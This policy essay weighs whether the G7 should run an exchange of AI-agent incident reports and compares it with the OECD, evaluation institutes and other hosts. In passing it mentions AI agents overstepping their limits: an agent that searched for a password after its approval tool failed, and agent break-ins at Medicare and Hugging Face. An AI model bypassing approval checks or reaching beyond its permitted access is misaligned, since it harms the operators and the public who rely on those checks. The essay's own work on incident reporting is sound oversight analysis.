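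Nuclear plants also have few operators, and governments know where they are, whereas AI agents can run in any hospital, office or utility. After an earthquake, the IAEA can ask a country's regulator about each of its reactors. A G7 contact point could not do the same for AI agents unless the country kept a register of them.

Physical evidence provides a check on nuclear reporting that agent reporting lacks. Radioactive material crosses borders whether or not a government reports it, and sick patients eventually appear in other countries' hospitals. An agent's actions may leave evidence only in private logs. Victims sometimes notice signs such as an unfamiliar login, but Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only when OpenAI wrote to it.

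Some AI agent failures would spread over weeks, like an epidemic, but others could move as fast as the WannaCry ransomware or the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. The record of cross-border reporting in health and nuclear safety offers little guidance on the fast failures.

As in all these fields, whoever reports an agent incident first often bears most of the burden, and early information is incomplete. One supplier's fault can also affect customers in many countries, as it can in cyber security and finance.

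The nuclear and health records support giving analysts a right to ask questions before they receive a formal report. The IAEA contacted Japan after its seismic centre detected the earthquake, and WHO contacted China after its staff found a public notice. In a G7 system, any contact point with a credible account from a victim, researcher or journalist should be able to question the country where the agent's operator or developer is based. When WHO asks a state to verify such information, the Health Regulations require the state to at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours, and the G7 could adopt the same limit. A government could still refuse to answer, as Iran's regulator did for a time, but the other members would know that a question was unanswered and could tell their own operators what to check.

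## Whether the G7 is the right body

Chan and colleagues assume that the G7 should host the exchange. During 2026, its members increasingly discussed sharing information on AI incidents, but by early December they had not agreed how to do it.

### What the G7 agreed in 2026

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors were the first to act. They agreed in Paris on 19 May to exchange more information because of frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Japanese briefing in Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

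Ten days later the G7's digital ministers issued a declaration with a section on secure AI. They recognised risks from design flaws, security weaknesses and misuse, and promised talks on making risk assessments easier to compare. They did not mention incidents. They referred to agents only once, when noting a French-led policy paper in a passage on energy and resources.

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), issued at Évian on 17 June, has one paragraph on AI. The leaders asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group to "enhance information sharing" as appropriate, and encouraged more dialogue between cyber security agencies. The group advises finance ministers and central bank governors, so this request covered banks and markets but not hospitals or power grids. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral attended a lunch at the summit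 the same day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), but the statement includes no request for incident reports from their companies.

The finance officials have also done the most practical work. In July the Bank of Canada (2026) described an exercise that simulated a large cyberattack on the financial sector in every G7 jurisdiction at once. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities practised a joint response. A similar exercise took place in 2024, and the US Treasury (2026) announced a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often.

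After a meeting in Bangkok in October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. No date was available when EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported the plan. The part of the French presidency's communiqué quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* mentions a discussion of cyber risks from frontier AI and of collective preparedness, but no exercises.

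Press accounts also differ about what officials would rehearse. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) describes cyberattacks that use AI, while the Financial Times, as cited by Radiocor, expected exercises on the dangers of frontier AI agents. A simulated attack would mostly repeat the earlier exercises. Simulating a bank's own payments agent sending money to the wrong accounts would be more useful, because supervisors would have to decide whom to tell when there was no attacker.

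The G7 came closest to the June proposal on 20 October, when its digital ministers met online. France then published a chair's statement, which is the presidency's account of the discussion and carries less weight than a joint declaration. Japan's communications ministry translated it, and *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reported its contents. According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach to sharing information on the risks and incidents of frontier models. It also covers unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, which the ministers had left out of their May declaration. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare break-in had become public since May.

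France listed four existing channels on which the members could build:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cyber security agencies
- the Cyber Expert Group, made up of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track

The statement included the option of a dedicated high-level group to connect these channels, including during a serious and fast-moving AI emergency, but the members did not decide to create it. Such a group could help ministers manage a crisis, much as CyCLONe does in the EU. Other staff would still have to run the contact points, because senior officials would not be reading first notices outside office hours.

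None of the four channels specialises in energy, health, water or transport. Nordtal's power cut involved no attacker and no bank, so it would not clearly belong to any of them. The statement also concerns frontier models, so an agent built on a small downloaded model could fall outside it.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 already has a reporting framework for AI, but it covers how developers follow a code of conduct rather than incidents. The international code, for developers of advanced AI, came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its 2023 G7 presidency. Developers have been able to report voluntarily since February 2025. The OECD published the first answers, from 19 organisations, that April. Answers to a revised version, from 31 organisations, appeared on 2 October 2026. Seven Japanese companies took part each time, so, as 春夏冬 points out, the increase came from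 outside Japan.

| | Hiroshima report | Incident notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A questionnaire | A suspected failure |
| Subject | How a company manages its risks | What a particular agent did |
| Sender | Developer | Operator, developer or victim |
| Readers | The public | Contact points and operators at risk |
| Use | Comparing companies' practices | Preventing the same failure elsewhere |

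A developer could describe its procedure for handling incidents fully and honestly without mentioning a single incident. A utility could read all 31 answers about company practices and still not know whether its own agent was faulty. Because the answers are published, companies also cannot safely describe weaknesses they have not yet repaired.

The framework could still help to prepare an exchange. It could ask each developer which phone number is answered at night, how long it keeps agents' logs, and when it tells the owner of an affected system about an incident. Governments would then know whom to call. But the framework is for developers, so it would not provide this information about hospitals and grid companies.

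### The Paris Declaration

France also pursued the subject outside the G7. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together around 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. The Élysée published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

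The third of the declaration's three commitments is close to what Chan and colleagues had asked for in June. Governments, researchers and developers commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alert systems essential for preventing "cascading systemic risks". They also see value in classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and early signs of serious harm. Governments could share this information with each other or with companies, and companies could share it with each other.

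The signatories were more cautious about how to do this, recognising only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The declaration has no reporting deadline, list of contact points or end date for the exploration, and a government could sign it without ever sending a report.

Two other promises are relevant to the incidents of 2026. Developers promised that they would be able to shut down models during training and internal use as well as after release. Governments offered secure channels for whistleblowers, who might report an incident that a company had noticed but not disclosed.

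The lists of signatories conflict. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada published a list of six states and noted that others could still sign. Of the six, only Canada and France belong to the G7. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. A day later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed. She joined the meeting online and called for international cooperation, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), a Jiji Press report that does not mention signing.

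The Dutch list is the better evidence because it comes from a government that signed and is later than the Canadian one. The Canadian text also lacks a reference to verification that the French and Dutch versions contain, so Canada probably posted an earlier version. On the Dutch list, four of the seven G7 states have signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Germany, Italy, the United States and the EU itself are not listed.

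The missing US signature matters most. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Germany and Italy already have reporting duties under EU law, so the exchange would lose less without their signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused most of the year's known incidents, signed.

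CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was unenforceable. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair on incident reporting, since signatories face no consequences for failing to report. The declaration is more useful as evidence of what governments and companies would publicly support. Five months after Évian, four G7 governments and the two developers with the most known incidents had accepted early warning as a goal.

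### The case for the G7

The argument for using the G7 rests on four premises:

1. Most leading AI developers are based in G7 states, whose governments can question them directly.
2. Eight participants are few enough to agree on a form and to warn one another in a single night.
3. The members trust each other with sensitive information.
4. Finance and cyber security officials already have working channels.

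If these are true, the G7 could start an exchange sooner than a larger organisation or a new one.

The first premise is largely true, with Chinese developers as the main exception. A hospital in Lyon could run a downloaded Chinese model, and no G7 government could compel the developer to explain a fault in it. The hospital would still be under French jurisdiction, so a mechanism that collected reports from operators would lose only part of the information.

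The October meeting provides some evidence that members prefer to discuss AI security in a small group. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the ministers for the item on protecting young people, but only the G7 members and the OECD took part in the item on AI security.

Trust is harder to establish and varies with the officials involved. Central banks have rehearsed crises together, and cyber agencies from three members published joint guidance on agents in May. Political leaders agree less. At Évian some European members pushed for stronger protection of minors online, which Al-Monitor reports has irked the United States. In September leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign at first, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The European Commission is also questioning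 two developers from the United States, which would be one of its partners in the exchange. Relying on agencies that already work together would be safer than relying on general goodwill between governments.

The existing channels are an advantage in finance, where supervisors in all the member countries have practised whom to call and how to agree on public statements. This practice would help if a bank's agent failed. In June the G7's cyber security agencies apparently also adopted a text, published by Cybersecitalia (2026), on the need for a shared understanding of cyber risks to and from advanced AI. It mentions the G7's guidance on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of the components inside a product. If Ferrand published such a list, utilities could see which model their agent used before anything went wrong. But a health ministry has no comparable G7 partner to call about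 a faulty prescription agent.

Overall, the premises support starting in finance and cyber security. They do not show that the G7 is ready to cover every critical sector.

### Objections and replies

**The G7 has no secretariat.** A direct exchange between contact points doesn't need one, because each government pays for its own office. Comparing reports does need permanent staff, which a member could provide. One precedent is the Rapid Response Mechanism, which G7 leaders created in 2018 to share information about foreign interference in their democracies. A unit in Canada's foreign ministry acted as its secretariat, so the files did not have to move when the presidency changed each January. That unit mostly followed campaigns that lasted for weeks or months. A desk for agent incidents would also need night staff, which would cost more, and one member would have to volunteer to host it.

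The G7 has also set up a fast channel without a secretariat before. In 1997, when Russia was a member and the forum was called the Group of Eight, it created a network of police and justice officials who could be reached at any hour. They used it to ask one another to preserve electronic evidence before someone deleted it, and dozens of other countries later joined. Contact points for agent incidents would have a harder job, because they would have to judge what a report meant for their own countries' hospitals and utilities.

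**The presidency changes every year.** The United States takes over in January 2027, and it did not join the Paris Declaration. It could leave the subject off the agenda, in which case the high-level group would probably remain only a proposal. One reply is that the exchange needs the United States more than it needs any other member, and a government may care more about a project it leads. American officials will also be designing the White House task force's reporting process when they begin to chair the G7, and could use the same form and contact office for the exchange.

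This reply depends on what Washington wants, which nobody outside the administration can know. France could reduce the risk before its presidency ends on 31 December by asking each member to name a contact point and agree to a test call every three months. Permanent offices would then be responsible for the work. Later presidencies would not have to renew the system, though they could still neglect it. The finance exercises are evidence that this can work, since they continued from Italy's presidency in 2024 to France's in 2026.

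**Every promise would be voluntary.** G7 governments have asked for sharing "as appropriate" and listed options without choosing any. The best reply is that national law should make reporting compulsory. Germany can compel Nordtal to report, and the G7 only has to get the German office to forward a summary. Even the binding agreements on epidemics and nuclear accidents carry no penalties.

The reply works well for European operators but is much weaker for American developers, because the voluntary exchange between governments would depend on voluntary reports from companies. Companies or governments could withhold reports without breaking a rule. Britain may not fill its own gap soon either. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated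 AI law. If other governments also wait for an agreement before they legislate, the G7 will have few compulsory reports from developers to share.

**Affected countries outside the G7 would be left out.** A duty to notify any victim's government would cover a case like Australia's. For wider warnings, the members could admit observers, as they did with Australia and New Zealand in the Rapid Response Mechanism. The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at Évian would not be enough because, as iTnews describes it, it would only give other countries access to advanced American models.

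Admitting observers would only partly answer the objection, because they would receive warnings under rules they had no vote on. Poorer countries might also lack the staff to run a contact point, although their hospitals may use the same agents. The G7 could pass on general lessons through the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, which includes 69 countries and the EU, but that group is too large for sharing details of unrepaired weaknesses.

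### Other possible hosts

Four other bodies could run all or part of the exchange. The table shows how each one does on the same tests, with Australia as the example of an affected country outside the G7.

| Host | Governments of leading developers | Permanent staff | Links to critical sectors | Fit for sensitive reports | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Most, including the United States | None | Good in finance and cyber security | Good | Outside |
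| OECD | The same | Yes | Mostly through ministries | Poor, with dozens of members | Inside |
| Network of AI evaluation institutes | The same | In national institutes | Weak | Moderate | Inside |
| Technology stability board | Undecided | Probably | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Five-country cyber partnership | United States, United Kingdom and Canada | In national agencies | Good for attacks | Very good | Inside |

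The OECD is the strongest candidate for the less urgent work. It already has the definitions, the common reporting form and the incidents monitor, and it publishes the answers submitted under the Hiroshima Process. It could maintain the form, remove duplicate reports and publish statistics without depending on each year's G7 presidency. It is less suited to urgent warnings because its AI work is mostly public, and a description of an unpatched water system should not go to dozens of governments at once.

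The **International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science** connects government institutes that test AI models. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Japan and the EU, along with Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. After an incident, its specialists could check whether other models make the same mistake. In Nordtal's case, they could give several models the agent's task, make the approval tool fail and count how often each model searched for a password. Few other bodies have the skills for this. But the institutes know AI developers much better than utilities, and the network has no emergency role because it exists to improve testing methods.

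Pairs of institutes can also act on their own. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the British and Canadian institutes will share information on frontier risks and consider joint evaluations and staff exchanges. Such pairs could test a common form quickly, although two countries would see fewer failures than eight.

Canada's technology stability board is still an idea. BNN Bloomberg reports that Evan Solomon wants it to evaluate AI models before their release, and that Prime Minister Mark Carney has suggested the Financial Stability Board as a template. Such a board would suit incident reporting less well than Chan and colleagues' other request, for governments to accept each other's safety assessments. The Financial Stability Board's history is still encouraging for the G7. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors founded its predecessor,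 the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999 with a small staff in Basel, and the G20 expanded and renamed it after the 2008 financial crisis. A small G7 exchange could grow in the same way, but a new board could take years to set up.

The **five-country cyber partnership**, which has the same members as the Five Eyes alliance, could probably begin soonest. Its agencies jointly wrote the May guidance on agents, and it would have been the natural channel for notifying the Australian government of the Medicare break-in. But it excludes France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the EU, so it would lack the reports that European operators must file and the AI Office's power to demand information. Cyber agencies might also decline reports of agent failures that involved no intruder.

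The G20 may compete with all of these in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" that would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability of people to intervene. The British government told an MP that it would publish its detailed priorities after the G20 summit in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 includes Australia, Brazil, India and China, so an agreement there on what counts as an incident would cover far more of the world's operators than a G7 agreement would. But few Western governments would give Russia, which is also a member, a list of hospitals whose agents could reach stored passwords.

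The G7 is the best of these bodies for making the political commitment and linking the contact points, because it includes both the American developers' own government and European members whose laws require operators to report. It would be poorly suited to keeping the records. The members could leave the form and the public statistics to the OECD and ask the evaluation institutes to reproduce failures. One member would still have to run the analysis desk, ideally for several years at a time. Canada has relevant experience from the Rapid Response Mechanism and a minister who is looking for partners, but no government has yet offered to run the desk.
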